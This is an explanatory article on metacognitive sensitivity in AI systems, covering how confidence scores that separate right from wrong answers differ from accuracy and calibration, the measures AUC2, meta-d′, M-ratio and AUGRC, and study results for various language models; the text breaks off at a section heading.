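# Metacognitive sensitivity in AI systems: how it differs from accuracy and when it improves human-AI decisions

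## What metacognitive sensitivity is, and how it differs from accuracy and calibration

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well an agent's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Psychologists developed the idea to study how well people monitor their own perception and memory. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, many of which can attach to each answer a number for how likely that answer is to be correct. This number is a confidence score. An AI with high sensitivity gives high scores to the answers it gets right and low scores to the ones it gets wrong. (Forecasters know the same property as discrimination or resolution.)

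Metacognitive sensitivity matters when an AI advises a person who makes the final decision. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025), which also tests the effect of sensitivity in an experiment, describes the usual arrangement. A person forms a judgment on a question with a fixed set of possible answers, sees the AI's answer and confidence score, and then either keeps the original judgment or switches to the AI's answer. A doctor who reads a scan alongside a diagnostic program is in roughly this position. Ideally, the doctor would switch whenever the program is right and the doctor is wrong, and keep the original judgment when the reverse is true.

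Accuracy, the share of an agent's answers that are correct, is little help with that choice. If an AI scored 70% on a test, the person knows that about seven in ten of its answers are right but not which ones, so they have no more reason to accept one answer than another. They should then always defer to the AI if it is more accurate than they are, and always ignore it if it is less accurate, unless their own doubts about a particular question give them reason to do otherwise. To do better, they need a signal that varies from answer to answer, and the confidence score is the most direct one available.

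### One hundred questions

Suppose two AIs answer the same 100 multiple-choice questions and each gets 70 right. The first gives every answer a confidence of 70%. The second gives each correct answer 90% and each wrong answer 40%.

Calibration is how closely an AI's confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If an AI is perfectly calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The first AI is perfectly calibrated, because it gave 100 answers at 70% confidence and 70 of them were right. But it has no sensitivity, because it gave its right and wrong answers the same confidence. The second AI has perfect sensitivity, because it gave every correct answer a higher confidence than every wrong one. Its calibration is worse than the first AI's, because its answers at 90% confidence were always right and its answers at 40% were always wrong.

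Now add a person who gets 60% of such questions right, including 60% of those the AIs miss, and who cannot tell which of their own answers are the good ones. With the first AI, the sensible policy is to accept everything, which yields 70 correct answers. With the second, the person accepts the 70 answers marked 90% and falls back on their own judgment for the 30 marked 40%. That adds 18 correct answers, for a total of 88. Nobody choosing between the two answers could do better, because on the other 12 questions both are wrong. (If the person tended to stumble on the same questions as the AI, the gain would be smaller.)

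A system can also have perfect sensitivity and poor calibration. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of a participant who reports 100% confidence in every correct response and 99% in every incorrect one. The scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, but anyone who takes them at face value will accept all the wrong answers too.

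| Confidence when right / when wrong | Average gap between confidence and share correct | Sensitivity | Correct answers for a person who takes the scores at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 70% | 0 points | none | 70 |
| 90% / 40% | 19 points | perfect | 88 |
| 100% / 99% | about 30 points | perfect | 70 |

The three systems are equally accurate, so accuracy gives a buyer no reason to prefer one. A buyer who compared their calibration would pick the first, which is no better for this person than the worst-calibrated of the three. Calibration still matters because, as Servajean and Servajean point out, poor calibration leads users to misread the score, but a score with zero sensitivity carries no information about which answers are correct.

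### Why calibration is easier to repair

The third AI in the table is easy to fix. Anyone with a record of its past answers can see that those scored 99% have always been wrong, and can replace that score with something near zero. One standard method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve to past scores and outcomes, then uses the curve to adjust each new score. The correction works only while new questions resemble the old ones, but it requires no change to the AI itself.

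Rescaling confidence scores this way does not change sensitivity. If the curve always rises, the answers stay in the same order of confidence. AUC2, a common measure of sensitivity, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. AUC2 depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling leaves it unchanged. Rescaling also cannot help the AI that always gives 70%, because all hundred scores would change to the same new number. Other information, such as the subject of each question, could reorder the answers, but this would add a new signal rather than rescale the old one. According to Li and Steyvers, better sensitivity typically requires changes to a model's architecture or training.

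### From human confidence to AI advice

The distinction comes from psychology, where researchers have long asked volunteers how sure they are of their answers. Early studies found that confidence and accuracy tend to rise together, though not reliably. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) separates two properties of these ratings. Sensitivity is how far apart the distribution of a person's confidence ratings for correct answers is from the distribution for wrong answers. Bias, or general over- or underconfidence, is where the two distributions sit on the confidence scale. A shy person may rate every answer low and a boastful person may rate every answer high, but either could be good or bad at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Fleming and Lau also warn that the same person will seem more sensitive on an easy task than on a hard one. The measure meta-d′ addresses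 this problem by taking task performance into account.

*Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) tested whether one person's confidence can help another person decide. Pairs of people saw two very brief displays of striped patches, one of which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. Each person first chose a display alone, and when the two disagreed, they discussed it and agreed on a joint answer. In the first experiment, 15 pairs whose members had similar visual skill did better together than their better member did alone. The benefit disappeared in a later experiment where partners could see each other's choices and learn the right answers, but not talk. It returned when another group could talk but never learned the right answers.

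A simple model fitted these results. Write *s*₁ and *s*₂ for the two partners' visual skill, meaning how sharply their choices respond to a difference in contrast, with *s*₁ the larger. Each partner communicates confidence, which amounts to the strength of the visual signal relative to that person's own noise, and the pair goes with the stronger confidence. The joint skill is then at most

(*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2.

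This exceeds *s*₁ only if *s*₂/*s*₁ is greater than √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A much weaker partner adds as much noise as the stronger one but far less signal. Bahrami and colleagues tested this by secretly degrading one partner's display. Most pairs whose ratio fell below 0.41 did worse than their better member.

The model assumes that partners report their confidence accurately. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, sharing it would not help. *The perceptual and social components of metacognition* (2016) supports this reading, finding that pairs with higher average metacognitive sensitivity gained more from working together. The finding is correlational, and the gain is measured against the average member of the pair, which is a lower bar than the better member.

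In *Metacognitive sensitivity*, a perspective article in *PNAS Nexus*, Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to AI advisers. People tend to trust an AI more when it gives high confidence ratings, sometimes even when its answers are poor. Explanations can also raise trust without improving decisions. Displaying confidence is therefore not enough. The experiments with pairs suggest that sharing confidence can make two judges better than one, but only if that confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones at least to some degree. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that people need to know how sensitive an AI's confidence is before they can decide how far to trust it and how much weight to give its advice.

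In their medical example, unusually bright patches on one type of prostate scan indicate cancer in one zone of the gland, while unusually dark ones indicate it in another. An AI might match doctors overall and still apply one zone's rule to the other. If it makes those errors with high confidence, its confidence scores will steer the doctor towards them.

Lee and colleagues list four things an AI could report: its answer (or its long-run accuracy), its confidence in that answer, its long-run sensitivity, and an account of how it reached the decision. They think most studies have neglected the sensitivity report. The work on human pairs gives some support to the claim that an AI's confidence ought to be sensitive, but it doesn't show whether people decide better when told how sensitive that confidence is. The pairs in the 2010 experiments exchanged confidence but were not told how good their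 partner's confidence was. Lee and colleagues offer no new data on this question, and they acknowledge the gap. They concede that a meta-d′ of 3.2 would mean nothing to most users, and suggest a thermometer-like scale or a demonstration of five to ten minutes with one sensitive and one insensitive AI. They say studies still need to test whether any of this works better than reporting the percentage correct. They also expect that some people will trust an AI to the right degree but still combine its advice badly with their own judgment.

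### The gap that sensitivity might help close

Metacognitive sensitivity is of practical interest because human-AI teams have a disappointing record. A team achieves complementarity (some researchers say "synergy") when its joint accuracy, meaning the accuracy of the final answers after human and AI judgments are combined, is higher than the accuracy of either the human or the AI alone. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) define this formally as the team making a smaller error on a given set of cases than the lesser of the two individual errors. They add that this is a relative standard, so a poor human and a poor AI can meet it by doing slightly better together. Nobody can check whether a team has met it until the right answers are known, whereas a confidence score is available when the decision is made.

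Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combinations performed better than humans alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the human and the AI alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses arose in tasks where people chose among fixed options, which is the advice setting described above. Combinations outperformed the human alone by 0.46 when the human was the stronger of the two, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

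One set of experiments in the review, by Cabrera and colleagues, shows the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, the people who most need the AI's help are the least able to spot its mistakes on their own, and they could benefit from a score that flags those mistakes.

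The same review found that whether people saw the AI's confidence made no significant difference, which is awkward for this view. But the review compared experiments that displayed confidence with experiments that did not, regardless of how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. An AI that gave 70% every time would have counted as displaying its confidence. The result is good evidence against expecting much from confidence displays in general, but it provides little evidence about displays whose scores separate right answers from wrong ones well.

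Later reviews still find the average shortfall, but they offer a reason for part of it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants learned the correct answers during the task. The average effect was towards complementarity with such feedback (0.12) and away from it without (−0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger where the AI also explained its answers, with averages of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may be responsible. The idea is still plausible, because a person working with the 100%/99% AI could discover what 99% means only by finding out which answers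 were wrong. The human pairs of 2010 managed without feedback, but they could talk to each other about how sure they were.

Even with newer AI, human-AI combinations still perform worse on average than the better of the two alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. In their October 2026 results, combinations beat humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from the 54 experiments that also measured the AI alone, and it drops to 0.20 when eight outliers are left out. Combinations did better where the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for new experiments, not as proof that dividing the work caused the improvement.

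## How sensitivity is measured

AUC2 can be calculated by hand. Suppose an AI answers five questions, three correctly with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrongly with confidence 0.7 and 0.5. Matching each correct answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so AUC2 is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half a pair, so an AI that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 has an AUC2 of 0.5.

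AUC2 is named for the area under a curve that plots two rates against each other. *Rescaling confidence* (2026), a study of how large language models (the systems behind chatbots) rate their own answers, defines both rates using a threshold above which an answer counts as high-confidence. The type-2 hit rate is the share of correct answers that are high-confidence, and the type-2 false alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that are high-confidence. Moving the threshold down the confidence scale traces the curve. Psychologists use "type 2" for judgments about one's own answers and "type 1" for judgments about the question itself.

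Machine-learning papers more often report a different AUC, which measures how well a system separates two classes, such as scans with and without cancer. For example, a program might give each scan a probability of cancer and answer "cancer" when that probability is above 0.5. Suppose two scans with cancer get 0.95 and 0.90, and two healthy scans get 0.85 and 0.20. The usual AUC is a perfect 1 because both cancer scans score above both healthy ones. But the program wrongly answers "cancer" for the healthy scan at 0.85. Its confidence in that error is higher than its confidence in one of its three correct answers (0.80 that the last scan is healthy), so AUC2 is only 2/3. The two measures are easy to confuse because many papers on language models call AUC2 simply "AUROC".

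### Separation

Li and Steyvers also use a second measure, separation (*d*), which is easier to build into a mathematical model. They first convert each confidence score *c* to log-odds, ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), which stretches out the ends of the scale: 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. They then assume that the converted scores follow one bell curve for correct answers, with mean μ₁, and another for wrong answers, with mean μ₀, both with the same standard deviation σ. Separation is the distance between the two means in standard deviations:

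*d* = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ.

Under these assumptions, *d* converts directly to AUC2:

AUC2 = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The √2 appears because AUC2 compares two random draws, and the difference between two independent draws has a standard deviation of √2 σ. A separation of 0.5 corresponds to an AUC2 of 0.64, a separation of 1 to 0.76, and a separation of 2 to 0.92. For the five answers above, *d* is about 1.12, which converts to 0.79. The count by hand gave 0.83, a small mismatch that is unsurprising with so few answers.

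### Why AUC2 rises with task performance

An AI that is better at a task also has more information for judging its own answers. For example, if a program that classifies sentences as positive or negative reads sentiment well, most sentences give it strong evidence for the right answer. It errs mainly on borderline sentences, where the evidence is weak, so its errors come with low confidence almost automatically. A program that reads sentiment badly often gets fairly strong evidence for the wrong answer, and it can't distinguish those errors from its correct answers. This second program will have a lower AUC2 even if it uses all the information it has.

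To correct for this, psychologists first need a measure of task performance. They use *d*′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how observers tell signals from noise. The theory assumes that each item produces some amount of internal evidence, which varies from item to item along a bell curve. Positive sentences produce more of it on average than negative ones, and *d*′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. It can be calculated from the answers alone:

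*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate).

Here the hit rate is the share of positive sentences the program labels positive, the false alarm rate is the share of negative sentences it labels positive, and *z* is the inverse of Φ. A program that labels 84% of positive sentences and 16% of negative ones as positive has *z* values of about 1 and −1, so its *d*′ is about 2. Because *d*′ uses both rates, a general tendency to answer "positive" doesn't distort it.

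In this theory, an ideal observer bases its confidence on the same evidence as its answer, and is more confident the further that evidence lies from the dividing line. Its AUC2 can be calculated exactly. The figures below assume equal numbers of each kind of item and no bias towards either answer.

| *d*′ | Accuracy | AUC2 of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
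| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All three observers judge their own answers as well as their evidence allows. The whole difference in AUC2 comes from the task.

### Meta-*d*′ and the M-ratio

Meta-*d*′ reverses this calculation by estimating, from the observed confidence ratings, the *d*′ an ideal observer would need to produce them. For each of the two possible responses, a researcher counts how often each confidence level went with a correct answer and with a wrong one. A fitting program then searches for the *d*′ that makes those counts most likely, while holding the observer's bias towards one response at its observed level. Meta-*d*′ equals *d*′ if confidence uses all the available information, and is zero if confidence is unrelated to correctness.

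Because the two numbers share a unit, their ratio is meaningful:

M-ratio = meta-*d*′ / *d*′.

A system with a *d*′ of 2 and a meta-*d*′ of 1.5 has an M-ratio of 0.75. Its confidence is as informative as that of an ideal observer with a *d*′ of 1.5. Ratios above 1 are possible when extra information arrives between the answer and the confidence rating.

The correction was designed for tasks with two possible answers, and it relies on the assumptions of signal detection theory, including the bell curves. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on six large sets of human data. To test them, Rahnev lowered the confidence of a few correct answers and raised that of a few wrong ones, and every measure fell as it should. But many depended strongly on task performance, and none had every desirable property. Earlier studies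 that Rahnev reviews had mixed results on whether the M-ratio is independent of task performance, and some found that it shifts when people use mostly the top or bottom of the confidence scale. In Rahnev's own data, such biases had only weak effects on the measures. Small samples also make changes harder to detect. Corrupting 2% of the ratings lowered the measures by an average of only 0.35 standard deviations of their normal fluctuation in blocks of 50 trials, compared with 1.04 in blocks of 400.

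### Three language models on three tasks

Servajean and Servajean had enough trials to avoid that last problem. They gave three language models from 2025, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, three two-choice tasks. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, or whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The sentiment task had 20,000 sentences per model and the others 10,000, with each sentence in a fresh conversation.

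| Task | Model | *d*′ | M-ratio | AUC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

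All nine M-ratios were below the ideal value of 1, ranging from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model had information about its answers that its confidence ratings did not reflect. AUC2 closely followed task performance, with a rank correlation of 0.9 between AUC2 and *d*′. DeepSeek's AUC2, for example, fell from 0.80 on sentiment to 0.57 on missing words, while its M-ratio barely changed and the differences between tasks were not significant. Its AUC2 fell because it was much worse at the missing-words task, not because it had less self-knowledge.

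When the models did the same task, M-ratio and AUC2 mostly agreed, because the models' *d*′ values were usually similar. The measures can conflict when both the model and the task change. DeepSeek on the sentiment task has a lower M-ratio than Mistral on the speech-or-writing task (0.69 against 0.77) but a higher AUC2 (0.80 against 0.67). Servajean and Servajean cite this pair as evidence of AUC2's weakness and recommend meta-*d*′ wherever the task allows it.

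Some AUC2 values are also low because many answers received the same confidence rating. Outside the sentiment task, Mistral gave almost all its answers one of two ratings on the five-level scale. On the missing-word task, its meta-*d*′ was 0.86. An ideal observer with that *d*′ and a fine-grained scale would have an AUC2 of about 0.64, but Mistral's was 0.55. Meta-*d*′ is meant to be unaffected by how a system uses the scale, which helps researchers studying what the system knows. But users see only the ratings, and cannot use them to rank answers that share the same one.

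### Open-ended questions

Most questions people ask a language model do not have two fixed answers. Cacioli (2026) faced this problem in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, which tested four small open-weight models on 5,000 trivia questions and 3,000 questions from a second set, at seven settings of output randomness. The study measured a model's confidence as the average log-probability it gave to each token of its answer, so the models did not have to report a number.

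The first version of the paper used the M-ratio. The questions did not fall into two classes, so Cacioli treated correct and wrong answers as the classes and log-probability as the evidence. As a result, *d*′ measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, which is sensitivity rather than task performance. Mistral-7B had the highest *d*′ (1.60) but the lowest accuracy of the four models on the trivia questions (42.7%), while Gemma-2-9B had the lowest *d*′ (0.95) and the highest accuracy (60.0%). Dividing meta-*d*′ by this *d*′ compared two summaries of the same confidence scores.

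In a revision of July 2026, Cacioli dropped meta-*d*′ for open-ended questions and replaced it with meta-*I*₂ʳ, a measure from information theory that does not need two classes or bell curves:

meta-*I*₂ʳ = (information that confidence gives about correctness) / (uncertainty about correctness without it).

Both quantities are in bits. If a model is right half the time, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether each answer is right. The score runs from 0, where confidence removes none of this uncertainty, to 1, where it removes all of it. Unlike the M-ratio, the measure doesn't account for how much the model could have known about its answers, so it is closer in purpose to AUC2.

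Cacioli also tested how much accuracy models gained when they abstained on the questions where they were least confident. Models with higher meta-*I*₂ʳ tended to gain more, though four models are too few to establish a general rule. Their final accuracy depended mostly on their starting accuracy. The table gives the trivia results when each model answers every question and when it answers only the half on which it is most confident, alongside the M-ratios from the first version.

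| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, confident half | Gain (points) | AUC2 | M-ratio (since dropped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% | 70.7% | 28 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 42.8% | 68.1% | 25 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% | 79.7% | 25 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% | 77.4% | 17 | 0.75 | 1.05 |

### Which measure matters to a user

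The M-ratio measures how much of the information a model has for a task is reflected in its confidence scores. This is useful to a developer because a low value means that the scores could improve even if the model got no better at the task. AUC2 and *d* measure how well a user can sort the model's answers into those to accept and those to doubt, whether the sorting is good because the model monitors itself efficiently or because the task is easy for it. In the pair where the measures conflict, DeepSeek's confidence scores reflect a smaller share of its information than Mistral's do, yet a user could sort DeepSeek's sentiment answers better than Mistral's answers about speech and writing.

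Liu, Gani and colleagues recommend otherwise in their July 2026 survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*. They argue that in a system that answers only when it is confident enough, a model with higher *d*′ but a lower M-ratio would do worse than a less accurate model with a higher M-ratio. Citing Cacioli's first version, they report his view that applications that depend on confidence should therefore favour models with high M-ratios.

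A formula from Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, makes it possible to check this. They score selective answering by the share of all questions that a system both answers and gets wrong, averaged over every possible cut-off from answering nothing to answering everything. They call the result AUGRC, and lower is better. If *a* is accuracy,

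AUGRC = (1 − AUC2) · *a*(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)².

AUGRC is half the total probability of two outcomes when two answers are drawn at random. The first term covers pairs with one right and one wrong answer in which the wrong one has the higher confidence. The second covers pairs in which both are wrong. An AI that is 70% accurate scores 0.15 if its confidence has no sensitivity and 0.045 if its sensitivity is perfect. Raising either accuracy or AUC2 while the other stays fixed always improves the score, which is not true of the older measure that Traub and colleagues want to replace.

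The M-ratio does not appear in the formula, so it can help only by raising AUC2, which a higher M-ratio usually does at a given level of task performance. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses the score to compare training methods for language models. It finds that RLCR, which rewards calibrated confidence, lowered AUC2 and made selective answering worse than in the original models.

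The speech-or-writing task is a fair test of the survey's claim, because DeepSeek had the highest *d*′ there and the lowest M-ratio. If the two kinds of sentence are equally common and the models favour neither answer, their *d*′ values imply accuracies of about 89.6% for DeepSeek, 87.6% for GPT-5 and 87.5% for Mistral. With these accuracies, the formula gives an AUGRC of 0.040 for DeepSeek, 0.038 for GPT-5 and 0.044 for Mistral. GPT-5 does better than the more accurate DeepSeek, as Liu and colleagues would predict, although the difference is within the margin of error. Mistral also has a higher M-ratio and AUC2 than DeepSeek, but does worse. So a higher M-ratio can perhaps outweigh slightly worse task performance, but not reliably, and we can't tell from the M-ratio alone when it will.

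Cacioli's trivia results, which the survey cites in support, count against it. The first version of the paper compared Gemma, which has a high M-ratio, with Mistral, which has the lowest. On the half of the questions each model was most confident about, Gemma was 77.4% accurate and Mistral only 70.7%. But Gemma started 17 points ahead in accuracy and gained less from abstaining. Llama-3-8B-Base is a better comparison for Mistral because the two started out almost equally accurate. Llama has the higher M-ratio and Mistral has the higher AUC2, and Mistral did better by two to three points.

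Accuracy and AUC2 together are therefore more useful than the M-ratio for choosing an AI adviser. However, AUC2 and AUGRC both average over every possible cut-off, while a user has to pick one. By the formula, Gemma is slightly better than Llama-3-8B-Instruct at selective answering overall (0.140 against 0.145, where lower is better), but Llama is ahead by about two points when each model answers only the half of the questions it is most confident about.

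## How sensitive current AI systems are

A language model does not come with a confidence score, so someone has to choose how to obtain one. That choice can change AUC2 as much as switching to a different model. Researchers mostly use one of three methods: they read the probability the model gives to the words of its answer, ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree.

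### Three sources of a confidence score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can use the probability of the chosen letter, such as A or B, as the confidence score. For a longer answer, the researcher can average over all the tokens, as Cacioli did with trivia questions.

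Token probabilities measure how likely certain words are to come next, not how likely the answer is to be true. Suppose a model would write "JFK" half the time and "John F. Kennedy" the other half. Neither wording has a probability above 50%, even though the model always names the same person. Token probabilities can also be far too high. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), they averaged 97% over 554 decisions by GPT-4.1, of which only 53% were right. When asked, the model stated an average confidence of 55%, which was much closer to its accuracy. But the two measures were about equally good at separating right decisions from wrong ones, with an AUC2 of 0.64 for token probabilities and 0.65 for stated confidence. Ordinary chatbot users also don't have access to token probabilities.

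A prompt can ask any model to answer a question and then rate its confidence, usually from 0 to 100. But the model generates this rating like any other text, and it tends to repeat a few familiar numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models and found that each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its total, so many answers shared the same rating.

Sensitivity also depends on when the model rates its confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares confidence stated before solving a problem with confidence stated afterwards. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, AUC2 was 0.50 before and 0.79 after. The gains were modest for factual recall, perhaps because the model has little working to draw on. However, Liu and colleagues describe a study of digit puzzles in which long reasoning improved the models' answers but made the models worse at judging them.

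To measure agreement, a researcher asks the model the same question several times with some randomness in the output. If eight of ten answers match, the confidence score is 80%. This requires generating ten answers instead of one, and for open-ended questions someone has to decide which answers mean the same thing. The method also fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, as it may with a common misconception it has learned, because the wrong answer then gets a score of 100%.

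*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares stated confidence with agreement among ten samples on the same questions:

| Model | AUC2, stated confidence | AUC2, agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Agreement did better only for the oldest model. Newer models may be more consistent, including when they are wrong, but four models are too few to tell. On other tasks in the same study, the AUC2 of stated confidence was only 0.62 to 0.75, so a result on one task is a poor guide to results on another. Confidence that a model expresses in words, such as "probably", may be even less sensitive. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) finds that, averaged over five models, such wording separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities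 did.

### Accuracy and sensitivity usually rise together

The broadest comparison is in an appendix by Li and Steyvers. It covers 102 variants of older open models, including Llama-2, Falcon and Mistral-7B, with 10,000 six-option questions per benchmark and confidence taken from the token probabilities of the options. On CosmosQA, a test of reading comprehension, accuracy and AUC2 had a correlation of 0.84. Differences in accuracy therefore went with about 70% of the variation in AUC2. (Many variants are the same model in a different size or with a different prompt, so this is a much smaller sample than 102 independent models.)

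Signal detection theory predicts a strong correlation between accuracy and sensitivity. The more accurate model is usually also the more sensitive one, so a buyer has to choose between accuracy and sensitivity only in exceptional cases, such as three Llama variants that had low accuracy but high AUC2 on CosmosQA.

### Figures from 2026

Three studies from 2026 report AUC2 for newer models. Dai and Wang asked models to state their confidence as a number on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, did the same with five GPT models on short medical cases. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, tested 13 "decision models" in October. A decision model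 picks from a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each, instead of writing text. The table gives the results for the models that stated their confidence as a number.

| Study | Model | Accuracy | AUC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Wang | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 0.88 |
| | Llama-4-Maverick | 76% | 0.84 |
| | Qwen3-235B | 79% | 0.82 |
| | Llama-4-Scout | 72% | 0.80 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 0.79 |
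| | Qwen3-30B | 68% | 0.74 |
| Nazzal | GPT-5 | 94% | 0.92 |
| | GPT-4.1-nano | 94% | 0.87 |
| | GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 0.79 |
| | GPT-5-nano | 71% | 0.64 |

Accuracy and AUC2 have a correlation of about 0.82 across Dai and Wang's six models, close to the figure for the older models. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks like an exception because it is more accurate than Llama-4-Maverick but less sensitive. However, its reported AUC2 of 0.79 is hard to reconcile with its confidence ratings. It gave a confidence of 100 to 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were right, barely more than the 78% for all its answers. If all the answers were pooled, that would limit AUC2 to about 0.57, even if the remaining ratings perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones. Averaging over three sets of questions may explain part of the gap, but the 0.79 should be treated with caution.

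Nazzal's apparent exception is also weak evidence. GPT-4.1-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1-nano and had a much lower AUC2, but it made only four errors in 108 scored trials. A different rating on one of them could have changed its AUC2 considerably. A fifth model, GPT-5.5, made no errors, so its AUC2 is undefined. This will happen more often as models improve, so researchers will need harder questions to measure sensitivity.

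Freyer and colleagues tested 13 models on 1,273 exam questions and found AUC2 values from 0.77 for Clef Flash to 0.90 for Decider V1.1 27B. The most accurate model, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, got 89% of the questions right. It gave 979 answers a probability of at least 90%, and only 26 of those (2.7%) were wrong. Of the 292 answers below that cut-off, 111 (38%) were wrong. A user could make good use of a score like this, but the error rate above the same cut-off differed between models. It was 1.7% for JEV and 12.8% for Solar Decide Flash. Kev 4B, the least accurate model, had an error rate of only 3.0% above the cut-off, but just 199 of its answers reached it.

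The study also shows how much sensitivity has to make up for when the gap in accuracy is large. The best generative model, GPT-6.1 Sol, got 96.9% of the questions right, with 40 errors. Someone who accepted Luna's answers when its confidence was 90% or above would accept 26 wrong answers and have 294 questions left, including two that Luna refused to answer. To match GPT-6.1 Sol, that person would have to get at least 280 (95%) of the remaining questions right, and those are probably the harder ones. Freyer and colleagues did not measure the confidence of the generative models, so their results don't show how much better a person could do with GPT-6.1 Sol's answers and a good confidence score for each.

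An audit of flagship models suggests that they differ widely in how well their stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), six models used a folder of documents to answer 41 finance questions, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol rated all 123 of its answers at 90 or above, and 83% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 rated 97 answers at 90 or above, of which 95% were right, and another 20 between 80 and 89, of which 65% were right. Sánchez does not report AUC2, but the counts in four confidence bands imply about 0.72 for Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers all fall in one band, so the bands cannot separate its right answers from its wrong ones, though small differences within the band, such as between 97 and 99, might. The test is small, and its automatic grader marked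 some correct answers wrong, so these numbers are rough.

Most published figures describe models from 2023 to early 2026. The newest models with an AUC2 reported in these studies are the decision models of October 2026, which are less accurate than the best generative models of the same month. None of the studies gives a figure for the strongest generative models of late 2026. If accuracy and sensitivity continue to rise together, those models should have a higher AUC2 than their predecessors on the same questions, but that is an extrapolation.

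### When the evidence conflicts

A high AUC2 can hide a weakness. Nazzal wrote 45 case descriptions of patients whose memory problems came from either Alzheimer-type disease or depression. The evidence varied in how strongly it favored one cause and in whether it was clear, conflicting or incomplete. Nazzal presented each case with three versions of the prompt. Some cases deliberately had no right answer, which left 108 trials to score.

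GPT-4.1-nano, the main model in the study, was more confident when the evidence was stronger. Leaving out information lowered its confidence by almost five points, but conflicting information had no detectable effect (a drop of less than a tenth of a point). Five of the model's seven errors came from one type of case, which combined moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type disease with signs of depression. It was right in 44% of those cases, with an average confidence of 73%.

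The overall AUC2 was about 0.87 mostly because nearly all the cases without conflicting signs were easy. The model's confidence was least helpful when the signs conflicted, which is when a doctor would probably most want a second opinion. This finding comes from one small model and one pair of diagnoses, so it may not hold for others, but it shows why a single average is not enough to judge an adviser.

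### Changing the scale

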